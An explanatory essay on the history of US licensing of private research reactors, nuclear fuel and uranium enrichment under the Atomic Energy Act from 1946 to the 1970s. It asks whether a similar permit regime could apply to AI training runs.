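# Licensing private research reactors and uranium enrichment under the US Atomic Energy Act, and whether the same could be done for AI training

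## What the law controls, and the government monopoly of 1946 to 1954

The United States controls nuclear material, and the machines that make or use it, under the Atomic Energy Act. Congress passed the first version in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and gave the government a near-monopoly. In 1954 it rewrote the Act to let companies and universities run reactors if they first got a federal licence. A university still needs permission before it starts up a small teaching reactor, and a company still needs permission before it enriches uranium, even if they never sell anything.

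### Fission, reactors and enrichment

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two and release energy, a process called fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, demonstrated it in December 1938. By the following March, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, experiments and theory indicated that each fission also releases two or three new neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. In a reactor running at steady power, an average of one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a bomb, the number of fissions multiplies until the material blows itself apart.

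Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not split but can absorb a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium. Plutonium splits readily and can serve as the explosive in a bomb. A reactor containing much uranium-238 therefore makes plutonium as it runs, whatever the reactor is used for.

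Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The early plants did this by exploiting the small difference in weight between uranium's isotopes. Each step raises the share only slightly, so a plant repeats the step many times. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent.

An operator who has enriched uranium to 4 per cent for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent for weapons, and the same kind of equipment can do the rest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves the 7 in a group of 175. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, which changes the figures but not the conclusion.

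In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared jointly that military and industrial uses of atomic energy depended largely on the same methods. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that the United States kept enrichment secret even after it began sharing reactor technology with other countries in the 1950s, partly because it feared that a national enrichment plant would give its owner direct access to weapon-grade uranium. When President Truman asked Congress in December 1950 for 1.05 billion dollars for new plants, including an enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky, he said the output could be used in weapons or in fuel for power reactors.

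A research reactor is much smaller than a production plant or a power station. Its users want the neutrons, and the heat is usually an unwanted by-product. They use the neutrons to study materials and to make radioactive isotopes for medicine. Students also use the reactor to learn how a chain reaction behaves.

### The Act of 1946

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House passed it on 20 July, after an argument over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the argument as sometimes bitter. Truman signed the Act, which gave control to civilians, on 1 August. A new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five members appointed by the president, took over from the Army.

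Truman had already given his reasons for a monopoly in a letter to Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor (Truman Library, 1946). He wrote that a monopoly's drawbacks were minor compared with the risk of letting private parties make or hold materials on which the safety of the whole country depended. He also wanted private firms to be able to develop devices that used atomic energy, and independent researchers to stay free to do their work.

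The U.S. Congress was more tentative in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It found the bomb's military significance evident, but wrote that nobody could yet determine how civilian use would affect society and that it expected to revise the law. Its aims included a higher standard of living and stronger free competition, but it put the "common defense and security" above all of them. That ranking explains why a law meant to encourage private enterprise began by excluding most of it.

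Under the central ban, in section 4, nobody could own a plant for producing "fissionable material", the 1946 term for plutonium and enriched uranium, or produce any of it, except as Congress allowed. Producing included separating the material from other substances, so the ban covered enrichment as well as making plutonium in a reactor. The Commission owned the plants and hired companies to operate them, such as Union Carbide at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

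Congress made one exception, allowing a private party to own a production facility if it was useful for research and if, in the Commission's opinion, it could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission had to judge what the facility could do, regardless of the owner's intentions. The government still took title to whatever the facility produced, paying just compensation, and Congress directed the Commission to inspect such work frequently.

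Under Section 5, the Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any made in the future, and nobody could possess or transfer it without the Commission's authority. The Commission could distribute some for research or medical treatment, but never enough for an applicant to build a bomb. It had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety standards or used the material for a purpose not described in the application.

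The law controlled natural uranium less strictly. Ore in the ground needed no licence, but once it had been mined, anyone transferring or receiving more than an unimportant quantity needed one under Atomic Energy Commission rules that took effect on 31 March 1947.

Under section 7, any use of atomic energy other than research, development or medical therapy needed a licence, and the Commission could not issue one until a report on that kind of use had gone to Congress and ninety days of session had passed. A further clause, probably the bigger obstacle, barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material in the process, except under the research exception or in the Commission's own plants. Since an ordinary uranium-fuelled power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, this came close to an outright prohibition on private nuclear power. The Commission could not waive the clause,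 so lifting the restriction took new legislation in 1954.

Congress also restricted the sharing of nuclear information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting information. Nuclear data counted as restricted unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. This rule later applied even to private researchers who had never worked for the government. The FBI had to investigate people before they could get access to restricted data through a licence or a government contract.

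Wilfully breaking the bans on production or possession was punishable by up to five years in prison, or by death if the offender meant to injure the United States. The Commission could also seek a civil court order to stop anyone it believed was about to break the Act, which may have been the more useful power for a regulator.

The government kept its monopoly at home, but the policy had much less effect abroad than its supporters hoped. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. SIPRI found no demonstrable effect of American secrecy and monopoly on the Soviet programme. The Soviet test also strengthened the position of those in the AEC who wanted to release more information to American industry.

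### What a private laboratory could do in 1950

By 1950 a university or company laboratory could do quite a lot of nuclear work. Its staff could do theoretical work and experiments, order radioactive isotopes from the government, and ask to borrow enriched uranium. In its report to Congress for 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) counted more than 6,000 isotope shipments and 485 American institutions using isotopes, for purposes as different as diagnosing brain tumours and studying the wear of piston rings.

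It could not own that uranium, though, build an enrichment plant of any significant size, or sell electricity from a reactor. It could not patent an invention useful only for producing fissionable material, and without security clearances its staff could not learn how the large reactors worked. In 1950, several companies asked the Commission about building reactors with private money, including some that would produce both power and plutonium. The Commission welcomed the proposals and said it was studying the problems.

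The AEC did approve one private project. In *Proposal of a Nuclear Reactor at North Carolina State College* (1950), Clifford Beck, a physicist at the college, asked the AEC to support a reactor in Raleigh for teaching and research. It would produce 5 kilowatts of heat, about as much as two electric kettles. Beck wanted a reactor with no secrets in it, so that anyone could study it. According to *The First Temple of the Atom*, by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, AEC officials were delighted because the project gave them a concrete reason to declassify. In November 1950 they released information on three low-power reactors, though Time magazine reported that large reactors and weapons stayed secret.

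The Commission approved the project and agreed to lend up to one kilogram of uranium-235, provided it was satisfied about safety and security. The college paid for the reactor, which cost about $150,000, not including the building.

The AEC had no procedure for licensing a reactor it didn't own, but it controlled the fuel. For a safety review, it turned to its Reactor Safeguard Committee, which it had set up in 1947 to judge the safety of its own laboratories' reactors. The committee required the designer to describe the worst plausible accident and show that the design could prevent or limit it. The college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction tends to damp itself as power rises, which made a runaway unlikely, and added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage.

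The college could not commit the money without early approval, but it did not yet have a finished design to approve. The AEC therefore approved the reactor in two steps, according to the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. The college had to deal with the most important safety questions in the design before construction could begin. The AEC then promised by contract to supply the fuel, but delivered none until the college had resolved all remaining issues and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *State's On-Campus Nuclear Reactor* (2016) gives its power as 10 kilowatts, double the original proposal.

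So the government could already hold back a private reactor before Congress wrote a way to do so into law. This is only one case, and an easy one, because the college cooperated and the regulator badly wanted the project to succeed. Security was also looser than the paperwork suggests. One visitor in the early years found a physics student with a guest book guarding the reactor, although the Commission had told Congress that the uranium would be "carefully guarded".

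### The categories in the present Act

The 1954 Act replaced the terms of the 1946 Act with ones that regulators still use. Section 11 of the 1954 Act defines them (42 U.S.C. § 2014, *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014)).

| Term | Present section | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 11(z); 42 U.S.C. 2014(z) | Uranium and thorium, and ores that contain enough of either |
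| Special nuclear material | 11(aa); 42 U.S.C. 2014(aa) | Plutonium, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235 |
| Production facility | 11(v); 42 U.S.C. 2014(v) | Equipment that can make special nuclear material in quantities significant for national security, or in a way that affects public health and safety |
| Utilization facility | 11(cc); 42 U.S.C. 2014(cc) | Equipment that can use special nuclear material, or atomic energy, on that scale or in that way; in practice, a reactor |
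| Restricted Data | 11(y); 42 U.S.C. 2014(y) | Data on atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, or on using it to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them |

Both facility definitions also cover important components specially designed for such a machine. Congress let the Commission determine by rule which equipment counts, so what the definitions cover can change without a new statute. The Commission can also add materials to the first two categories.

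An enrichment plant is a production facility in the ordinary sense of the words, and the law treats it as one for exports. But Congress later removed enrichment equipment from the definition of "production facility" for domestic licensing, and a company that wants to enrich uranium now applies under the rules for nuclear materials.

None of these definitions mentions a sale. Much safety law applies only when a company offers a product to the public, and until then the company can often build and test what it likes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the legal duty begins when somebody takes possession of the material or sets out to build or run the machine. Section 2013 of the code describes the aim as government control over the "possession, use, and production" of such material and of atomic energy itself, no matter who owns it. Congress added the words about ownership in 1964, when it let private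 parties own special nuclear material. By then it thought the government no longer had to own the material to control it, and the same law stated that the change did not reduce the government's power to regulate.

From the start, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote atomic energy and police it. With the Raleigh reactor, for example, officials assured Beck that they were "practically unanimous" in expecting approval while their own safety committee still had questions to ask. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and a separate energy agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons programme. The code still defines "the Commission" as the Atomic Energy Commission, so anyone reading the licensing provisions has to substitute the NRC.

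Some people now propose similar controls for artificial intelligence. A developer creates an AI model in a training run, a long computation on many chips. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The developer later deploys the model by using it or letting other people use it, but by then the weights exist and someone can copy or steal them. Could the law require permission before a training run begins, as it does before a reactor starts?

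## Private reactors get licences, 1954 to 1964

By 1953 the ban on private reactors was producing some awkward arrangements. *Controlling the Atom*, by the NRC historians Mazuzan and Walker (1984), describes the AEC's plan for the country's first large nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. A local electricity company, Duquesne Light, would run the plant. It could own the turbine and generator but not the reactor, so the AEC kept the reactor and charged the company for the steam.

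Several companies wanted to go further. The Monsanto Chemical Company, which had approached the AEC in 1950 along with other firms, planned to sell its reactors' plutonium to the government to make up for electricity too expensive to compete. In response, the AEC gave some companies' engineers security clearances so that they could at least study its reactor designs. In June 1953 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, eighteen senators and representatives who oversaw the AEC, began a month of hearings with more than fifty witnesses. Nearly everyone thought atomic power would matter to the economy, but most also thought the government would have to keep paying for part of it.

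The United States didn't urgently need electricity from reactors. A presidential commission had warned in 1952 that fossil fuels might run short as early as 1975, but that was more than twenty years away. Mazuzan and Walker think international prestige did more to hurry Congress along. Britain was making progress with power reactors, and the Soviet Union might do the same. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, spoke in October 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw countries short of energy towards the Soviet side. President Eisenhower asked Congress to change the law in February 1954, and he signed the new Act on 30 August.

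The committee's lawyer, George Norris, took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs radio stations. A reactor owner would need one permission to build a reactor and another to run it, just as a broadcaster needed one to build a transmitter and another to go on air. Congress said much less about what the regulator should check, and left the standards to the AEC. The phrase "health and safety of the public" appears throughout the 1954 Act, but the Act doesn't define it, and Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of it in the record.

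### The licences

Section 101 prohibits anyone from making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a production or utilization facility without a licence, except for the government's military work. The AEC then had to decide which machines counted as such facilities. Harold Price, the AEC lawyer in charge of writing the rules, proposed a threshold of 100 grams of special nuclear material a year, below which his experts saw no real danger to security or health. He left out particle accelerators and X-ray machines. He also left out equipment that could not enrich uranium to 10 per cent, because ordinary industrial centrifuges might otherwise have needed a licence.

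Reactors of any size needed a licence. In its report on the first half of 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) listed applications for a 0.1-watt research reactor and a 100,000-kilowatt power station. The Ford Motor Company wanted a reactor to show to the public in its Rotunda building in Dearborn, Michigan.

Section 103 covers commercial reactors. The applicant must show that the reactor will serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will use, follow the safety rules and share technical data with the regulator. The licence can last up to forty years. The regulator must refuse a licence if the reactor would endanger national security or public health, or if the company is under foreign control.

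For the first ten years the AEC issued no licences under this section. It could issue one only after finding in writing that a type of reactor had "practical value", which both the AEC and the Joint Committee took to mean that the reactor could compete on cost with other sources of energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported that it had made no such finding by the end of 1964. A finding would in effect have ended direct federal aid for new reactors of that type. In May 1964 the coal industry and the mine workers' union, which had reason to want the aid stopped, petitioned the AEC to make one.

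Every private power reactor of the period had a research licence under section 104. That section covers reactors for medical treatment in part (a), reactors that would demonstrate practical value in part (b), and other research reactors in part (c). University reactors normally come under part (c). It directs the regulator to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as it needs to protect security and public health, and to leave room for "widespread and diverse" research. A research reactor still needs a licence and a safety review, but the regulator must be able to explain why each requirement is necessary.

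The fuel needed separate permission under section 53. Under the Act as passed in 1954, the government owned the fuel and a licensee only held it, on terms that had to prevent any user from building a weapon. The AEC could grant this permission in the same document as the reactor licence, but the applicant still had to ask for it and justify the amount of fuel.

Under Section 185, an applicant whose plans are acceptable first gets a construction permit, which states the earliest and latest dates for finishing the work. If the builder misses the latest date without good cause, the permit lapses. Once the reactor is complete, the applicant updates its application. The regulator issues the operating licence only after finding that the reactor matches the application and will run in accordance with the Act and the rules.

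### One reactor, step by step

The Armour Research Foundation, a contract laboratory attached to the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, had the world's first privately owned and operated reactor, according to Illinois Tech (2025). The Raleigh reactor was three years older, but it belonged to a state college and had started up without a licence. Both reactors ran on uranium dissolved in water. Atomics International built the Chicago reactor, which had a power of 50,000 watts, according to a 1958 film that the engineer Touran (2025) put online in *Armour Research Reactor*. The reactor cost $700,000, according to Time's *The Age of Research*.

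The reactor started up in mid-1956. The AEC's full reactor rules had taken effect only that February, so the foundation must have done much of the early work under interim arrangements. The rules turned those arrangements into a regular series of steps.

An applicant usually began by talking to the AEC's staff. There were many long meetings, because nearly every design was new and the staff wanted to know whether a project was feasible before a formal application arrived. The application then had to show that the applicant had enough money and technical skill. Members of the Joint Committee worried that a builder short of funds would take shortcuts. If the AEC turned a project down at this point, the applicant lost little except time and the cost of design work.

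Applicants submitted the hazard analysis with their application. The AEC had been asking its own contractors for such reports since 1951, and it adapted the format for private reactors. The report described the reactor and how it would be run, then listed every possible hazard, with the calculations and experiments behind each estimate. For the site, it had to cover where spilled liquid would drain, what an earthquake might do, which way the wind would carry a release, and how many people lived in its path. Full-time AEC staff reviewed the report and passed it to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to the committee that had examined the Raleigh design.

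In 1955 the hazards group had one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries, but within a year it had grown to fourteen professionals. Clifford Beck, who had proposed the Raleigh reactor, headed the group by the end of 1956. It had few fixed standards to apply. The rules required "reasonable assurance" that the applicant would comply and that the reactor would not endanger the public, and in practice this was a matter of expert opinion. Still, the reviewers could send back a design or reject a site before construction began.

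The construction permit allowed the applicant to start building. The AEC could issue one provisionally, with some technical information still missing, if it had reasonable assurance that the applicant could build the reactor safely and would supply the rest later. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in early 1956 that he expected the agency to issue provisional permits for all the demonstration power reactors and many research reactors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology got its permit that May, for a 1,000-kilowatt reactor on its campus in Cambridge.

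Nobody could lawfully build a reactor without a permit, but a company could buy many of the parts without one. Price's group had considered licensing parts such as special pumps and the mechanisms that move control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the reaction. It decided against this because the parts could do no harm until somebody put them into a reactor. Export controls and secrecy rules already covered some of them.

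The AEC then carried out the completion check that section 185 requires. It compared the finished reactor with the application, including any changes it had approved, and reviewed the safety questions it had left open in a provisional permit. It could still refuse a licence and leave an expensive reactor idle. If satisfied, it issued the operating licence, which allowed the owner to load fuel and run the reactor within stated limits. Armour's licence was number R-3. General Electric got a construction permit for a small power reactor near Pleasanton, California, in May 1956, and the first operating licence for a private power reactor in August 1957.

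Reactor operators needed their own licences, which the AEC had not wanted. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that a reactor's owner should be responsible for its operators. Senator John Bricker replied that "pulling the wrong lever" might matter to a whole community, and Strauss gave way. A year later Strauss suggested asking Congress to drop the requirement. Price advised him to wait, noting that only four people in the country would need a licence straight away, all of them at Raleigh.

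Price wrote a simple rule for licensing operators, based on how the government licensed pilots. An operator had to pass an operating test and a medical examination, and the employer decided whether he was trustworthy. In the first half of 1956 the AEC issued sixteen of these licences, each for one reactor or test assembly, and Armour's was among them. Even a licensed reactor couldn't run without a licensed operator.

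Fuel loading could then begin. At Armour, Atomics International also needed a licence for the 3.5 grams of uranium-235 inside the control system's neutron detectors. To start a reactor like this one, operators add the fuel solution in small batches and count neutrons after each. The count climbs increasingly steeply as the mixture approaches a self-sustaining chain reaction, which lets the operators estimate how much more to add. The first such reaction produces too little power to warm the water noticeably. The operators then measure how strongly each control rod affects the reaction, check the shielding for leaks, and raise the power in stages towards the licensed limit.

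Time reported that in Chicago an alarm bell rang and a dial lit up with the words "REACTOR ON". The AEC could still lower a limit or close the reactor after that, because the Act, as listed in the United States Code, has separate sections on modifying and revoking a licence.

Later paperwork from the same laboratory shows that the AEC could also stop a request without ruling on it. *Elimination of ARF, Chicago, IL* (Wallo, 1985), a review in the Department of Energy's files, includes copies of the foundation's letters. By January 1959 the foundation held five licences: one for the reactor, one for special nuclear material, one for source material and two for radioactive by-products. That month it asked for permission to hold up to 200 grams of highly enriched uranium for research in its metals laboratory. The AEC asked for more justification and got no answer. In October the AEC wrote that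 it would treat the request as abandoned unless it heard back within thirty days. The applicant had to justify the request, so the AEC never had to prove that 200 grams would be dangerous.

### May building start before the reactor is proved safe?

Section 185 left open how sure the regulator must be, when it lets someone start building a reactor, that the finished reactor will be safe to run.

The test case came in 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor in Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder keeps its neutrons fast, whereas most reactors slow them down because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. It is designed to make more fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses. The core of an experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955,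 and engineers did not yet understand well how a larger one would behave in an accident.

In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC that it lacked the information to be confident the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC issued a provisional construction permit in August anyway. Three trade unions with members in the area objected, and the AEC held a hearing but kept the permit in force. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960. The Supreme Court restored it in June 1961, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*.

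The unions had a reasonable argument from the Act's text. The AEC had to find that the public would be adequately protected before it issued a licence, and under section 185 a construction permit counted as a licence for the Act's other purposes. The unions argued that the AEC therefore had to make its full safety finding before construction began.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, answered that Congress had provided for a second decision after construction, and that the AEC did not have to make a definite finding on safe operation until then. For a provisional permit, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that the company could build a reactor of this general kind and run it safely at that site, and it had found that. Reactor designs were changing fast, and the company could keep working on the unsolved problems during construction. Brennan also gave weight to the AEC's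 reading of the Act because the AEC had followed it from the beginning, and the Joint Committee knew about it and had not objected.

Brennan answered the concern about money by saying that the company was building at its own risk. It knew that it might never get an operating licence and that everything it spent might be wasted. The Court would not assume that the AEC would ignore the law to rescue the investment.

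Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this was unrealistic. He wrote that once a company has put millions into a plant, the momentum is on the company's side, not the public's, and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". He thought the AEC had to settle the safety question before the company spent that money.

Some of what Mazuzan and Walker report supports him. They write that even a conditional permit gave a company some assurance that an operating licence would follow, which makes it hard to believe that the builder carried the whole risk. The Detroit project was also part of the AEC's Power Demonstration Reactor Program, under which the government helped pay for research on new designs. The AEC judged proposals for that programme partly on the applicant's assurances that it wouldn't abandon the work. After asking a company to promise to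 finish a reactor, the AEC would probably have found it hard to stop the project halfway.

Douglas's rule, though, could have kept new kinds of reactor from being built at all. It demanded proof of safety before construction, and some safety questions about a new design can be answered only after somebody has built and tested the components. The Raleigh college had faced a smaller version of this problem.

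In 1957 Congress had already given the advisory committee a basis in law and required its reports on reactor applications to be public, so that doubts like those of June 1956 would come out before the AEC decided. The Detroit reactor got its operating licence and sustained its first chain reaction in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident can't settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas, because we can't tell from it whether the money already spent had influenced the AEC.

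### Fuel on loan

A company could, in principle, have defied a licensing decision and finished its reactor, but it would have had no fuel to run it, because the government owned the fuel and lent it to operators. The AEC could therefore stop a reactor by withholding fuel as well as by refusing a licence.

In 1954 the Joint Committee insisted that companies could own reactors but not the fuel. The AEC and most of industry thought this was impractical, but the committee believed that Congress would never pass a bill letting private parties own enough material for a weapon.

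The AEC itself needed the president's permission before it could promise enough fuel for the power stations that American companies had announced. President Eisenhower gave it in February 1956, when he set aside 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for peaceful uses, half of it for reactors and research at home. Small users needed permission from the AEC. By the end of June 1956 it had issued 24 separate licences for special nuclear material, not counting those built into reactor licences. One of them let Owens-Corning Fiberglas hold 50 grams of uranium oxide for an experiment with glass fibres.

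The threat to withhold fuel was weaker in practice than in law. AEC officials thought nobody would invest in a power reactor without a guaranteed fuel supply, so they had owners apply for fuel and a reactor licence together and planned to supply fuel for the licence's full forty years. The AEC also used its fuel loans as a subsidy, waiving the usual rent for seven years in the first round of its demonstration programme. The Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which was building a power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, would pay no rent until five years after it got its operating licence.

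Government ownership also affected how closely the AEC watched the material. The first draft of the fuel rules, in February 1955, required licensees to keep double-entry accounts, measure every shipment and take physical inventories. The commissioners thought this was too strict, and the next draft dropped all of it. Price argued that a company that had to pay for any uranium it lost would protect it, as banks protected gold, which was worth less. He said the AEC didn't care whether a licensee kept its records "on the back of an envelope", as long as it had them and inspectors could see them.

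Strauss saw that this might not stop an enemy who was secretly collecting enough uranium for a weapon and didn't care what it cost or what the penalties were. Price replied that the AEC would also carry out inspections, and Kenneth Nichols, then the general manager, warned that detailed rules would interfere with private business. The commissioners approved the looser version, which protected the government fairly well against careless borrowers but much less well against dishonest ones.

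By the early 1960s the loans were becoming expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the fuel it would have to own for power reactors might tie up three or four billion dollars by 1980. It sent Congress a bill in March 1963, and President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964.

The Act introduced private ownership gradually. Companies could own special nuclear material immediately. After 1970 the AEC could no longer lease new fuel to power stations, and by the end of June 1973 their owners had to buy or return any fuel they still leased. Until the end of 1970 the AEC also had to buy the plutonium that licensed domestic reactors made from AEC fuel, at no more than the plutonium's estimated value as reactor fuel. The leasing deadlines applied only to power reactors, so universities could keep borrowing fuel.

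A power company that owned its fuel no longer had to worry that the government would demand it back. It still needed a licence to possess the fuel, and it had few other sources for more, because in 1964 the government owned every production enrichment plant in the United States. From 1969 the AEC could enrich a customer's own uranium for a fee, but it would do so in its own plants.

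## Private centrifuge research is permitted, stopped and reopened, 1960 to 1973

Few companies could have afforded an enrichment plant like the government's, even with a licence. The AEC's three plants worked by gaseous diffusion. Pumps pushed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, through porous barriers, and the molecules containing uranium-235 got through slightly more often because they are lighter and move faster. At full capacity the plants used 6,000 megawatts, enough for Philadelphia, San Francisco and Denver together, according to *Supplying enriched uranium*, a 1973 article by Abajian and Fishman, two executives of the centrifuge company Electro-Nucleonics.

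A gas centrifuge is much smaller. It is a cylinder that spins so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 in the gas nearer the middle. American scientists tried the method during the Second World War but gave it up because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner, helped solve that problem for the Soviet centrifuge programme. In 1958 the AEC recruited him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

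One pass through a diffusion barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004. Zippe's published machines multiplied it by 1.1 to 1.2. To enrich natural uranium to 4 per cent, a plant has to multiply that ratio by nearly six, which takes at least 400 steps with barriers but only 10 to 20 with centrifuges. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a plant needs many of them side by side at every step, in a network called a cascade. A centrifuge's maximum separating capacity rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, so doubling the speed allows up to sixteen times as much separation.

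A company could therefore start with a few machines and add more, and so could a government that wanted a bomb.

### The memorandum of February 1960

On 19 February 1960 Algie Wells, who ran the AEC's Division of International Affairs, wrote to the State Department about this danger. He warned in *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (Wells 1960) that if development went well and the technology stayed unclassified, 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon have the money, electricity and skills for a production plant. Apart from preparing the uranium gas, the work was mostly mechanical engineering.

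Wells compared costs with the AEC's price list for enriched uranium. A plant based on the published German design would produce uranium-235 at about ten times the AEC's price. With a refined German model, which anyone could buy, the cost would fall to two to four times that price. General Electric had studied a better machine for the AEC and thought that, after 6 million dollars of research, a plant could roughly match the AEC's price within five years. The plant would cost 17 to 24 million dollars and use about one megawatt of electricity. It could make 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for about ten weapons.

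Wells concluded that, for a country seeking a bomb, the centrifuge might already be as good as a plutonium reactor, or slightly better. The main drawback was that the technology was still unproven and the best designs had not yet been published.

The AEC had meanwhile allowed a private American firm, Thor-Westcliffe, to try the machines. The firm had a licence to import seven of the refined German centrifuges and planned to link them in an experimental cascade to find out whether enrichment could be profitable. Seven machines alone were no threat. Even if each had separated as well as the best that Zippe described, the seven connected in series would have enriched natural uranium to only about 2.5 per cent uranium-235.

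Thor-Westcliffe could have learned something valuable, though, because it was about to work on a step that, as far as the AEC knew, nobody had mastered. A week after Wells wrote, Union Carbide, which ran enrichment plants for the AEC, reported no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. The report's main conclusion, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), was that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant for a few weapons. Such a plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for diffusion.

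Wells didn't propose to stop the firm. He was more worried about Germany, where universities and companies were doing all their centrifuge work in the open and might be slightly ahead of the United States. He wrote that if the Germans and the Dutch refused to keep their work secret too, there might be no real purpose in classifying the American work.

*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) reports that General Electric and Dow Chemical hoped to develop the centrifuge as unclassified work. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, passed this on to Secretary of State Christian Herter in mid-1960, along with a complaint about the "dead hand of bureaucracy". McCone thought secrecy and export controls would work only for a while, but he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it was "worth trying".

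The allies were more willing to classify centrifuge research than American officials had expected. Britain had already classified its own. West Germany announced in October 1960 that it would do the same, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research at the University of Bonn, told the AEC that he preferred industrial secrecy because he thought state secrecy would discourage research and investment. In the United States, Zippe's report of June 1960 was the last unclassified publication on the technology for years.

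### How the AEC could control private researchers

The AEC needed no new law to impose secrecy at home. Restricted Data includes all data on producing special nuclear material, so an improved centrifuge design is secret as soon as somebody works it out, whoever that person is. Officials call such information "born classified" because nobody has to decide to classify it, as an official must with ordinary government secrets.

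The Act does not forbid private engineers to create Restricted Data, but it does forbid them to pass it to anyone who isn't authorized to receive it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that someone without a security clearance could even make a discovery and then have no right to possess it. A company could hardly run a centrifuge project without the AEC's cooperation, because engineers without clearances couldn't lawfully share their results with one another or with investors.

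In July 1960 the State Department sent allies the AEC's guide to what the AEC would keep secret. This included the design and operation of cascades, whole plants, and new or improved centrifuges, including any whose rotor wall moved at 400 metres a second or more. Zippe's published machines ran at about 350 metres a second. The AEC was trying to protect future improvements, since it could not take back what its own researchers and the Germans had already published.

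Companies could get classified information through access permits. The 1954 Act did not expressly provide for giving Restricted Data to businesses, so the AEC used its administrative powers to start a permit programme in April 1955. A permit let a company see data on civil uses of atomic energy that it could use in its "business, trade or profession", provided its staff had security clearances. By mid-1958, 1,417 permits were in force, about 58 per cent of them for data classified as Secret, according to an AEC report in the online collection of ICAAD, a legal advocacy group.

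The AEC gave out centrifuge data much more sparingly. Burr cites an AEC task force report of about January 1967, which found that only some 500 to 600 people had ever had clearances for it, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. With so few people involved, the AEC could contact every company that had the information.

### The AEC asks four companies to stop

The AEC began by cutting off new information. Until then, a limited number of companies that met the AEC's criteria had been able to see its centrifuge work. On 23 November 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, that industry would get nothing the AEC had developed after 30 June 1964 (National Security Archive, 2022). Companies could still use what they already knew and do their own research.

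In the middle to late 1960s the AEC went further and asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuge enrichment that it had allowed under access permits. All four complied. This account comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which relies on a law review article from about a decade later and does not name the companies or give the exact date.

The AEC's reasons were probably those its officials gave for tightening secrecy around the same time. Seaborg presented the 1965 restriction as part of an effort to keep the technology from spreading to more countries. The 1967 task force concluded that centrifuges, particularly the AEC's latest ones, could help more countries get nuclear weapons, and get them sooner. The United States was then preparing to negotiate a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It would have been awkward to let several companies develop a machine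 that the government was asking its allies to keep secret.

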